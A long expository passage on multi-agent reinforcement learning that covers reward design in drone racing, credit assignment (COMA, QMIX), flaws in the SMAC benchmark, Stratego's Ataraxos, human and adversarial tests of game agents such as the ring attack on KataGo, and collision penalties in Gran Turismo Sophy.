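In AlphaStar's and OpenAI Five's ablations, every agent had opponents. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, varied both the reward and the presence of a rival. They trained simulated racing drones in four ways:

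| | Alone | Against a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward | Reward for getting closer to the next gate | The same, plus a reward for gaining on the rival |
| Sparse reward | Rewards for gates and laps | The same, but larger for the drone in the lead |

The sparse reward, which the paper describes as a reward for winning the race, also depends on other behavior. A drone earns 10 for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind the rival, and 50 for completing a lap in the lead. It loses 2 for a crash that ends its race, 0.1 for each step in contact with something, and a small amount for commanding fast rotations. On a track with six gates, a drone that leads for a whole lap earns 110 before penalties, and one that trails throughout earns 30.

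A lap takes about six seconds, so a competent drone receives a reward roughly once a second, while the win-or-loss agent in Dota 2 received one only at the end of a match. The drone also learns where to go from the gates and what to avoid from the crash penalty. The drone's reward is sparse only compared with one that arrives at every step. It still leaves the drone free to choose its path between gates, its speed and how it deals with the rival.

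Pasumarti and colleagues first tested the drones that had trained alone. Each flew 50 runs of three laps on each track:

| Track | Dense reward: runs completed | Dense reward: average lap | Sparse reward: runs completed | Sparse reward: average lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 100% | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s |
| Figure-eight with obstacles | 0% | None completed | 98% | 5.72 s |
| Complex | 98% | 5.68 s | 94% | 6.42 s |
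| Complex with obstacles | 0% | None completed | 0% | 10.08 s |

The dense reward produced faster drones on open tracks and useless ones on tracks with obstacles. The obstacles were placed so that a drone must first move away from the next gate, which reduces its reward. Over the whole detour, the losses and gains nearly cancel, much as they do in the potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues, so the detour is still a good plan. But the losses come first, and a drone that always turns back never receives the later gains.

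The four kinds of drone then raced one another in simulation, with 50 races for each pairing on each track. Drones trained with the sparse reward and a rival won 91 percent of their races on average. They won all 50 races against drones trained alone with the dense reward on the open figure-eight track, and 42 of 50 on the open complex track. Their lowest win rates were 62 and 66 percent, against the other two kinds on the open figure-eight. Pasumarti and colleagues report that many of the lost races involved a collision or erratic flying by the opponent.

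The large improvement came only from removing the dense reward and adding a rival together. Adding a rival while keeping the dense reward didn't help, and often made the drones lose more. Removing the dense reward without adding a rival produced slower drones.

The likely reason is that a rival changes what earns the sparse reward. A drone training alone has nobody to overtake it, so it presumably counts as leading at every gate. Speed then helps it only by bringing rewards sooner and fitting more gates into an episode. A drone that reaches a gate just after its rival gets half the reward for that gate and can lose the whole lap bonus. The two-by-two design shows that competition and the sparse reward work well together, but it can't separate the effect of the rival's behaviour from the effect of the pressure to be fast. A further test could give a lone drone the same rewards for beating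 a recorded lap.

Two details of the comparison favoured the drones that trained with a rival. Each such run produced two drones, and the researchers tested the one that had earned more reward in training. On the obstacle tracks, many opponents could hardly finish a lap, so a drone could win just by completing the course.

The researchers also flew the trained policies on real 32-gram drones without further training. Drones trained with a rival and the sparse reward differed in average speed by 0.43 metres per second between simulation and reality, compared with 0.76 for those trained alone with the dense reward. The first group also crashed less often and was the only one to complete the real figure-eight track with obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that a rival's unpredictable behaviour prepared the drones for unfamiliar conditions, but leave this idea for later work.

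The real races, only three per pairing, were less one-sided. On the complex track, the drone trained with a rival and the sparse reward won two races against the one trained alone with the dense reward and drew the third. It also beat that opponent on the figure-eight, but both finished with the same average win rate. It had drawn all three races against the weakest opponent, the drone trained with a rival and the dense reward. The sparse-reward drone crashed twice in those races while clearly ahead, because its training had not prepared it for a rival that flew so badly.

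One test gives unusually direct evidence of a learned tactic because it changes only the state of the opponent. Against an active rival on the complex track, the drone averaged 5.9 metres per second and passed the final gate at 8.3. After the rival had crashed, the drone slowed to an average of 5.3 and passed the gate at 5.4. With no rival left to beat, crashing was the main way to lose the larger rewards. The reward had no term for slowing down when ahead. The researchers also describe a drone that blocked its rival by flying wide into a gate, but they illustrate this with a single race.

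### Team spirit in Dota 2

When a team wins, its members have to learn from a result that they produced together. In OpenAI Five, the team-spirit setting, τ (tau), controlled how much of each hero's reward came from the team's average:

hero's final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

At 0, each hero collects only its own reward, and at 1, all five receive the average.

Sharing encourages sacrifices but adds noise. Suppose a hero can give up 1 point of its own reward so that a teammate gains 2. The table shows how this changes the hero's final reward. It also shows how much of the random variation in that reward comes from teammates, if all five heroes' own rewards vary equally and independently:

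| Team spirit | Weight of own reward | Weight of each teammate's reward | Gain from the sacrifice | Variation due to teammates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | −0.64 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.04 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | +0.20 | 80% |

The sacrifice helps the team at every level of team spirit, but it increases the hero's own reward only when team spirit is above about 0.83. At that level, roughly half the variation in the hero's reward is unrelated to its own actions.

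Berner and colleagues tested several values of team spirit early in training. A value of 0 worked best at the start, up to a rating of about 125, and 0.5 reached 150 and 175 fastest. This fits the idea that a beginner needs clear feedback on its own actions before it can benefit from shared rewards. The researchers expected a value of 1 to be best later, since the team's result is what counts, and raised OpenAI Five's setting from 0.3 to 1 during its long run. But the early tests stopped well short of expert play, so they don't show whether that expectation was right.

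### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Team spirit requires a separate reward for each hero, but in many team games the agents only receive a shared reward. An older way to give each agent its own reward is the difference reward, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as the team's reward minus what the team would have received without a given agent. To calculate it, a developer normally has to replay the situation with the agent removed or doing something else, which many games don't allow.

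Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the replay with a prediction. Their method, COMA, trains a network called a critic to estimate Q, the team's expected reward after a particular combination of actions. For each agent, it then calculates

advantage = Q(actions taken) − average of Q over this agent's possible actions

The average weights each action by the agent's probability of choosing it, with the teammates' actions held fixed. It is called a counterfactual baseline because it estimates what would have happened if only this agent had acted differently.

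Suppose two soldiers each attack or retreat with probability 0.5, and the critic predicts these results:

| | Second soldier attacks | Second soldier retreats |
|---|---|---|
| First soldier attacks | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| First soldier retreats | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The four expected results average −0.2. If the first soldier attacks and the second retreats, the expected result is −0.4. Subtracting the average as an ordinary baseline gives both soldiers an advantage of −0.2, which discourages the attack as well as the retreat.

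COMA treats the two soldiers differently. With the second soldier retreating, the first could expect −0.4 from attacking and −0.8 from retreating, for an average of −0.6. Its advantage is therefore −0.4 − (−0.6) = +0.2. With the first soldier attacking, the second could expect +0.8 from attacking and −0.4 from retreating, for an average of +0.2. Its advantage is therefore −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6. COMA makes the first soldier's attack more likely and the second's retreat less likely, although the team probably lost.

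Because the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's own action, it reduces noise without biasing the average update, as the value function does in the policy gradient. The method assumes that the critic's predictions are right. If both soldiers rarely attacked together during training, the critic may give that combination the wrong value, and the update may then penalize the wrong soldier's action.

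Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the original StarCraft. Each unit had its own agent, which saw only its immediate surroundings, while the critic received information about the whole battle during training. The enemy was the game's built-in program. The reward was shaped, with payments for damage and kills as well as for winning. They trained each method 35 times per battle, which is far more repetition than in the large runs:

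| Units on each side | Separate critics | Shared critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% | 35% |
| 5 marines | 58% | 71% | 81% | 66% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 19% | 39% | 47% | 63% |

The figures are average win rates. Comparing the second and third columns of results shows the effect of the counterfactual baseline, which added 4 to 10 percentage points. The size of the gain is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap in three of the four battles, but the average win rate rose in all four. Giving the agents a shared critic made a larger difference, from 13 to 27 points. In the battle with mixed units, even COMA did worse on average than a simple rule under which every unit advanced and attacked the same enemy. Foerster and colleagues thought that the main obstacle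 to larger teams was exploration, because several agents must try the right actions at the same time.

### Dividing up the team's value

Another family of methods trains agents to predict the value of each available action, called Q, and then choose the action with the highest Q. The number of possible combinations of a team's actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so learning a separate Q for each combination quickly becomes impractical. An agent that can't see its teammates' choices also couldn't use these values to pick its own action.

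Value decomposition networks give each agent its own value function, based only on what that agent observes, and train the sum to match the team's reward:

Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Each agent can then choose its own best action, and together the choices maximise the sum. In the example of the two soldiers, the closest fit gives each soldier 0.3 for attacking and −0.5 for retreating. The sums are 0.6 if both attack, −0.2 if only one does and −1.0 if neither does. The true values are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.8, so each prediction is off by 0.2, but both soldiers still correctly attack.

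Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaced the sum with a more flexible formula, which a second network calculates. They required only that

∂Q_team / ∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent a

which means that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. As *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, each agent's ranking of its own actions then agrees with the team's ranking while the other agents' actions stay fixed. The formula can bend the sums 0.6, −0.2 and −1.0 into 0.8, −0.4 and −0.8, which fits the example exactly. It can also change with the state of the whole battle, because the team needs the second network only during training.

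The rule fails when an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. Suppose a lone attacker always dies, so the result is −1.0 whenever only one soldier attacks. Attacking is then better than retreating if the other soldier attacks, and worse if the other retreats. No fixed ranking of one soldier's actions is right in both cases, so QMIX can only approximate the values.

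In StarCraft II battles, Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX learned faster and won more often than value decomposition networks or agents that learned independently, especially when the team contained different types of unit. Their ablations showed that QMIX needed both the flexible formula and information about the whole battle to do well consistently.

### Winning without watching the game

Researchers can compare such methods only if they test them on the same tasks. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of 14 battles in which a separate agent controls each unit and the game's scripted program controls the enemy. Some battles call for a particular technique. For example, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, can defeat five Zealots by alternately retreating and firing, and six Zealots can hold off 24 Zerglings by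 blocking a narrow corridor.

An agent in SMAC sees enemies within nine units of distance and can shoot them within six. By default, agents receive reward for damage, kills and victory. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend that everyone use this reward so that results are comparable, but they also provide a sparse option of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Most SMAC results therefore concern teamwork with a shaped reward against an opponent that does not learn.

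The benchmark had a more serious weakness. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents whose only inputs while playing were the number of steps since the battle began and their own identity. These agents couldn't see enemies, teammates or their own health, so they could learn only which action to take at each step.

In several battles, including one with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, the blind agents did as well as agents with normal observations. In others, such as 27 marines against 30, they did worse but still won often. Ellis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, QMIX and a version of PPO for teams. At least one of them trained a good blind policy in all but four of the 14 battles, and the corridor battle was one of those four.

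This was possible because each battle began with the same units in the same places, and the scripted enemy behaved much the same way each time, so a sequence of actions that won once would usually win again. Finding the sequence could still be hard, so SMAC did test whether a team could discover techniques such as concentrating its fire. But a high win rate didn't show that the agents were responding to the enemy or to one another. The battle with Stalkers and Zealots has the same line-up as one that Rashid and colleagues used to test QMIX, so part of the evidence for QMIX may reflect how quickly it learns a fixed sequence of actions.

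A second test supported this reading. Ellis and colleagues took trained QMIX agents and tried to predict the team's estimated value from the time alone, with all other information about the battle hidden. For most of a battle, the typical error was only 5 to 10 percent of the average value.

Their replacement, SMACv2, randomises unit types and starting positions in each battle, and varies sight and attack ranges between units. In a harder version, only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it, so teammates who don't see it must infer its position from that agent's behaviour. Blind policies no longer learned to win, and leading algorithms that had nearly perfect scores on the old battles struggled with many of the new ones.

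## Tests against people and against opponents built to find weaknesses

An agent that responds well to the opponents it trained against may still fail against a new one, who can do things they never did. A match can show more about the agent's weaknesses when the player knows that its strategy is fixed, gets many games and is offered a prize for winning, because the player can then look for a weakness and use it again. Someone who plays the agent once, without knowing that it is a program, has little chance of finding one.

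### How Ataraxos plays Stratego

Stratego players secretly arrange 40 pieces each and then take turns moving. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces, and the weaker one normally leaves the board. Capturing the enemy's Flag wins the game. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, whereas a Texas hold'em player can have only 1,326 two-card hands.

*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which uses three neural networks. A setup network arranges the pieces, one square at a time. A move network gives every legal move a probability and predicts the result of the game. These two networks learned without human games, using the regularised self-play described in the section on the choice of opponents. The reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and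 −1 for a loss.

The setup network learns from the final result alone, while the move network combines later predictions with λ set to 0.5, so it relies heavily on its own value estimates. Training games averaged almost 1,300 moves, so the final result alone would have been a noisy guide to any one of them. The developers also discarded about three quarters of the moves, those with estimated advantages closest to zero. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster. To their surprise, the agent also learned more from each game and reached a higher final strength.

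The third network, the belief network, guesses the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. For example, a piece that has never moved may be a Bomb or the Flag, because neither can move. The network learned from the finished agent's games against itself, in which the true identities were recorded.

Before each move, Ataraxos searches ahead. If it has 20 legal moves, it draws about 50 possible arrangements of the enemy pieces from the belief network. It tries every move against every arrangement, which gives 1,000 short simulations. In each one, the move network plays both sides for another 39 moves and then predicts the result. The average prediction for a move is its estimated worth, q. The agent then picks its move at random with the probabilities

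new probability ∝ (r^0.002 × p^0.02 × e^q)^(1/0.022)

where p is the move network's own probability and r is the probability under a reference policy that picks a piece at random and then one of that piece's moves. The factor p keeps the search close to what the network learned in training. Suppose that there are two moves with equal r, and that the network gives the first 80 percent and the second 20 percent. The table shows how often Ataraxos would play the second move, with and without that factor:

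| Estimated lead of the second move | With the pull towards the move network | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 31% | 99% |
| 0.02 | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 73% | Over 99.9% |

A lead of 0.05 equals 2.5 percentage points in the chance of winning, counting a draw as half a win. Without the pull, the search would act on far smaller differences than that, including ones that exist only because the simulated opponent plays oddly.

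Sokota and colleagues measured what this costs by rating several versions of the program:

| Version | Elo rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 2,218 | 2,177–2,266 |
| Search that assumes the opponent arranges and moves pieces at random | 2,148 | 2,108–2,188 |
| No search | 2,095 | 2,091–2,100 |
| Full search without the pull towards the move network | 1,733 | 1,701–1,761 |

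The version in the bottom row is much weaker than the one that doesn't search. The only opponent in its simulations was a copy of the agent, so its search found moves that worked against its own move network, and many of them failed against anyone else. This is a small-scale example of the problem of familiar opponents.

The full search added 123 points to the program's rating, but search with crude guesses about the hidden pieces already added 53, and the confidence intervals of the two versions overlap. These results qualify the explanation in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which reports the work's publication in *Nature* and calls the belief network the key advantage.

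### The match against Pim Niemeijer

In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who had won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to his play. The games were spread over three weeks so he could rest and prepare, and he received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one.

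If the games were independent and the players equally strong, a given side would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive games about once in 3,800 series. The games weren't independent, since Niemeijer could learn from each one, but that should have helped him. The former world champion Vincent de Boer considered this chance to learn a large handicap for the program. A month later, visitors to the world championship played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

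The developers also trained a version for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with fewer pieces, and arranged series of 50 games:

| Version | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Axel Hangg, ranked fourth in the world | 29 | 4 | 17 |
| No search | Sébastien Crot, ranked third | 36 | 2 | 12 |
| No search | Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | 26 | 3 | 21 |
| With search | Pim Niemeijer, second series | 31 | 5 | 14 |

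Niemeijer did worse in his second series than in his first, even though he began it with 50 games of experience against the same setup network. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that he had found a reliable way to win. The evidence would be much weaker without search, because the result in the third row, 26 to 21, is quite likely between equal players.

### What the games show about bluffing

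A Stratego player can bluff by chasing a strong enemy piece with a weak, unrevealed one, as if it were stronger. According to the players who faced it, Ataraxos rarely used some common human bluffs but used others that people consider far too risky. They found it hard to identify its pieces from the way they moved. It put strong pieces near the front and hid the Flag in a back corner more often than people do, though people find a Flag there hard to defend. It was also unusually willing to accept a draw early in a game when continuing would have put it at a disadvantage.

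Such play fits the earlier poker calculation, in which a bluff is worthwhile if opponents back down often enough, even if it looks reckless. But the only evidence is players' impressions. Counting how often each bluff occurred and how often it worked would show whether the agent's mix of bluffs and honest moves was close to optimal or merely unfamiliar. Unfamiliar bluffs can work against people for a while, even if a prepared opponent could exploit them.

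### The missing match against DeepNash

Ataraxos never played DeepNash, the earlier Stratego program that won 42 of 50 ranked games against people. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match and offered to build whatever was needed, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

DeepNash and Ataraxos can therefore be compared only by their results against human players. DeepMind (2022) reported an all-time top-three ranking for DeepNash on Gravon, an online Stratego site. Sokota and colleagues object that most players had left Gravon by then, and that only 25 appear in its final ranking for 2022. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a flaw and exploit it repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine. Its losses included games against Niemeijer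 and most of the other top-ranked players it met. Ataraxos's record of 38 wins and two losses at the 2025 event looks much better, although it faced different opponents.

Training Ataraxos took 163 million games and cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games, which Sokota and colleagues estimate would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million.

### The Dota 2 Arena

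OpenAI Five's match against OG, the reigning champions, lasted only two games, and Irpan (2019) pointed out that one ranking placed OG only about eleventh in the world at the time. OpenAI also knew that clever strategies could exploit its earlier one-against-one program, but it did not know how far this was true of the five-hero system. From 18 to 21 April 2019, it let anyone try to beat OpenAI Five in an event called the Arena. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, the agent's learning was switched off, so a method that worked once had a good chance of working again.

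Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five. The agent lost 42 games, to 29 different teams, and won 99.4 percent, counting 3,140 abandoned games as wins. People often left when they were losing, and some left as soon as they had seen which heroes each side would play. Without the abandoned games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 percent, so its win rate depends little on whether they are excluded or counted as wins. Nobody knows how many of the teams that left would have recovered.

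The bot's losses were concentrated among a few teams. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games, just over six hours into the event. One team won ten games, nearly a quarter of all human victories. Teams that won at least once won 24 percent of their games, but this figure partly reflects luck because it excludes equally good teams that never won.

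Little is known about how the winning teams beat the agent. The first was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, which won after 45 minutes with 34 kills to 24, according to ONE Esports. One team won three games in a row and another won ten, which WIN.gg took as a sign that they had worked out the best strategy against the agent. A stronger test would be for other teams to copy these two teams' play and report all their results, including losses.

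OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, told GamesBeat that players had worked together to catalogue the agent's weaknesses but found no exploit that was easy to carry out. The agent's 99.4 percent win rate can't establish this by itself, because an average over thousands of teams mostly measures how the agent does against people who have no special method. If one team had found a method that worked nine times in ten and used it in 15 games on the last evening, the overall win rate would have fallen by only about 0.2 percentage points.

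### MaNa's exhibition win

DeepMind's AlphaStar beat TLO and MaNa 5–0 each, using a different agent from its league in every game, so neither player could learn one agent's weaknesses and exploit them in a later game. In January 2019 MaNa played another game, live, against a new prototype, and this game revealed more than the previous ten. The prototype had to move a camera around the map and had trained for only seven days, but DeepMind internally rated it almost as strong as the agents that had beaten him.

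MaNa repeatedly flew a transport with a few strong ground units to the edge of the agent's base. Each time, the agent turned its large army around to defend, and the transport left before the army could catch it. While the army marched back and forth, MaNa built a force that could defeat it, and he won. A human professional would probably have left a few suitable defenders at home after the second or third raid.

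One game isn't enough to tell whether the camera, the shorter training or the raids decided the result, but it does show that an agent with a high rating in its league can still have a simple weakness. The prototype's rating came from games against other agents. If few of them raided this way, the prototype could do well without learning a better response.

### Trained adversaries in Go

People find weaknesses slowly, but a training algorithm can search for them over millions of games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used this approach against KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any person. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learned through self-play and search.

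Researchers kept KataGo's network fixed and trained an adversary to beat it, much as AlphaStar's main exploiters trained against the main agents. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. Had it started against the full program, it would have had no wins to learn from.

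The first adversary exploited a scoring rule common in computer Go, which requires a player to capture stray enemy stones before the game ends. KataGo sometimes passed before capturing them. The adversary beat KataGo when KataGo did little or no searching, but human amateurs easily beat the adversary. Since KataGo beats any amateur, the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

After the researchers closed this loophole, a second adversary found a weakness in KataGo's judgement of the board. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe and predicts an almost certain win until shortly before the capture, when it can no longer save the ring.

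This adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at search settings that make KataGo superhuman. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72 percent. More search gives KataGo only limited protection, because the search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches.

People could copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then used the ring strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that a professional would expect to win with against anyone. The adversary won a few percent of its games against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without any training against them, so the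 weakness isn't limited to one network.

### Attempts at a defence

An obvious remedy is to train the program on the attack. KataGo's developers added positions with such rings to its training, which protected it against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each:

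| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions taken from the known attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training a new adversary and then a new defender | 81% |
| Replacing the usual network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently | 78% |

All three defended programs were still superhuman against ordinary opponents. Most of the new adversaries that won reliably used variations on the ring, so the defended programs had learned to recognise particular rings but not how to judge rings in general. The third result makes it less likely that the flaw comes from one network design. The training itself may be the cause, since all the programs learned mainly from games between similar players.

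The second defence resembles a small league with exploiters. In AlphaStar's short comparison, exploiters made the main agents stronger, but the researchers measured this against a fixed set of test opponents. Tseng and colleagues used a harder test, because each adversary could train against the finished defender. League training can improve an agent's results against every opponent tested so far and still leave it vulnerable to a new one.

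### Strangers as partners

In Diplomacy, a board game about war in Europe before 1914, seven players give secret orders to their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once. A single unit can rarely defeat another, so players need support from their neighbours. In the "no-press" version they can't send messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA through self-play, without human games. It reached a superhuman level in a two-player version of Diplomacy, between France and Austria. An agent trained the same way for the full seven-player game did well among copies of itself, but badly when placed alone among six agents whose training had begun with human games. One of those agents also did badly when placed alone among six trained only through self-play.

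Strength alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, since a stronger agent should do well in both settings. Bakhtin and colleagues take it as evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria, each with its own conventions about whom to support and how to reply to a hostile move. In the zero-sum two-player version, an agent that plays close to an equilibrium loses little by ignoring how people usually play. With seven players, it can make moves that are sound by its own conventions and still get no cooperation from the others.

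Anchoring the agent to human play largely solved the problem. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin and colleagues first trained a network to imitate human players. Their agent, Diplodocus, then chose its actions roughly by the rule

probability of an action ∝ h × e^(q/λ)

where h is the probability that the imitation network gives the action, q is the action's estimated worth, and λ sets the strength of the anchor. (This λ is unrelated to the one in credit assignment.) The rule has the same form as Ataraxos's search, with human play in place of the agent's own policy. If two actions are equally good, Diplodocus prefers the one that people usually choose, and it departs from custom only when the gain is large enough. During self-play its simulated opponents followed such a rule too, so it practised against players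 that were competent and recognisably human.

In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. The agents had learned the human players' conventions, so the players could not easily attribute the result to a difference in conventions.

Dota 2 seems to depend less on shared conventions between teammates. OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself, yet it could control some of the heroes on a team while people controlled the rest. OpenAI had expected this to need special training and was surprised at how well it worked. But OpenAI reported no comparison between mixed teams and teams made up only of the agent, so it is unknown how much performance drops, if at all, when people replace some of the copies.

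### Rare gaps or a fault in the training

One reading of these failures is that they are rare gaps in otherwise sound strategies. On this reading, self-play covers most of what matters, and training against more varied opponents will fill in the rest. Ataraxos's results support this reading, because the best human player had 20 games and a financial incentive to find a weakness but won only once. The Dota 2 results also support it, although it is somewhat unclear how to interpret the team that won ten games.

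On the second reading, the gaps come from the training method. Training rewards whatever beats the training opponents, and positions that never arise in those games contribute nothing to the policy gradient. If neither copy of an agent builds large rings, neither learns to judge them, however many games they play. An exact equilibrium strategy would have no such gaps in Go, but nothing guarantees that a neural network will reach one.

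The Go experiments favour the second reading, at least when the opponent is free to search for a weakness. KataGo was stronger relative to people than OpenAI Five was, and people had used it for more than three years before the ring attack appeared. Strong results against human players were therefore poor evidence that no simple exploit existed. The failures of the two defences that relied on training against attacks also fit this reading, since the defended programs coped with the attacks they had trained on but lost to new ones. Still, nine rounds are few, and training against a much larger and more varied set of adversaries might work better. The attackers could also play millions of practice games against a fixed copy of their target, which most opponents cannot do.

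More variety in self-play is unlikely to help an agent in Diplomacy. Self-play can produce many sets of conventions, but the agent can't learn from it which set a particular group of people uses. It has to learn that from their recorded games or by playing with them.

In Stratego the question is open, because none of Ataraxos's opponents in these matches was trained specifically to beat it. Other researchers should be able to afford such a test, since the developers have released their code and a training run costs less than $8,000. They could train several agents against different mixtures of opponents, then measure how often a new adversary learns to beat each one.

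## Simulated racing and driving: learning restraint from penalties

A racing driver can sometimes win by pushing a rival off the track. An agent that trains only to win has no reason to avoid this unless it loses races that way, so developers who want a clean driver have to supply one. An agent may hold back from an action for four different reasons:

| Source of restraint | Example | What could undo it |
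|---|---|---|
| The simulator enforces a rule | A car can't brake harder than its tyres allow | A change to the simulator |
| The reward contains a penalty | The agent loses points for touching another car | A gain larger than the penalty |
| The action tends to lose | OpenAI Five's early heroes kept away from Roshan | Success with the action, if the agent still tries it |
| The agents have adapted to one another | Cars from two lanes take turns at a merge | Traffic with a different custom |

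Researchers can't tell why an agent drives politely just by watching it, but they can find out by retraining it without the penalty or with different opponents. Removing the penalty after training doesn't change its driving, because the agent uses the reward only during training.

### What a bump costs

Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and bumping a rival raises an agent's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. The average reward rises from 0 to 0.2, so bumping is still worthwhile if the expected penalty is below 0.2. If officials notice only half of all bumps, the penalty for each one they notice has to exceed 0.4 to deter the agent. Against a rival who loses control more easily, the same bump might raise the chance of winning to 70 percent, and the expected penalty would then have to exceed 0.4.

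A large penalty has its own cost, because honest overtaking sometimes ends in contact too. Suppose that trying to pass also gains 0.2 on average, that a skilled driver touches the rival in 10 percent of attempts, and that a beginner does so in 50 percent. The table shows the average gain after the penalty:

| Penalty per contact | Deliberate bump | Skilled driver's pass | Beginner's pass |
|---|---|---|---|
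| 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| 0.3 | −0.10 | +0.17 | +0.05 |
| 1 | −0.80 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| 3 | −2.80 | −0.10 | −1.30 |

An agent trained with a penalty of 0.1 drives recklessly, while one trained with a penalty of 3 never overtakes. A penalty of 1 suits a skilled driver but teaches a beginner to stop overtaking. Like other learned avoidance, this habit can persist after the driver becomes skilled enough to overtake.

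### Gran Turismo Sophy

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, Sony AI's agent for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. In official races, human stewards review collisions, and the game slows a penalised driver's car to 100 km/h in certain parts of the track. The rules are ambiguous, and the stewards consider the context, such as how the contact affected the cars involved. The game reported contact between cars to the agent, but not whether anyone deserved a penalty.

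The developers therefore wrote their own penalties. On each step, a tenth of a second, the agent's reward was a weighted sum of terms that included these:

| Term | Amount before weighting |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the track, or zero while off course |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby rival, negative if the rival gains |
| Leaving the track | −(time off course) × speed² |
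| Hitting a wall | −(time in contact) × speed² |
| Any collision | −1, whoever caused it |
| Hitting a car in front | −(difference in velocity)² |

The passing term is symmetric, so an agent can't collect it repeatedly by dropping back and overtaking again. Without it, an agent behind a fast rival learned to follow, because it could earn plenty of progress reward without risking a crash. The developers had to add the passing term to overcome this caution, which came from the rewards for ordinary driving.

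Immediate penalties also suited the agent's short horizon, which was about 9.6 seconds with a discount factor of 0.9896 and ten steps per second. A slowdown 30 seconds after a collision would have counted for only about 4 percent of its full weight.

At first the developers tried to judge who was to blame for each collision. The more accurately they tried to assign blame, the more aggressive the agents seemed to stewards and test drivers. The final version penalised every collision, regardless of fault. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h, this was not enough, but raising the penalty made the agent "very timid". The developers instead added a second penalty for that track. It applied when the agent hit a rival from behind or from the side on a straight, or was in a collision on a bend, unless a rival had started that collision by running into the agent from behind.

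Wurman and colleagues tested the penalties by removing parts of them and racing the resulting agents in teams of four. These agents were notably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsporting. This is good evidence that the penalties produced much of GT Sophy's restraint. In solo time trials, agents trained without the off-course penalty left the track more often and had slower laps, so a penalty need not make a driver slower.

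### Opponents that brake early

Self-play alone did not prepare GT Sophy to race people. A person may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent that has followed only copies of itself may run into the car ahead. An opponent's mistake, which would help a chess player, can get a racing driver penalized.

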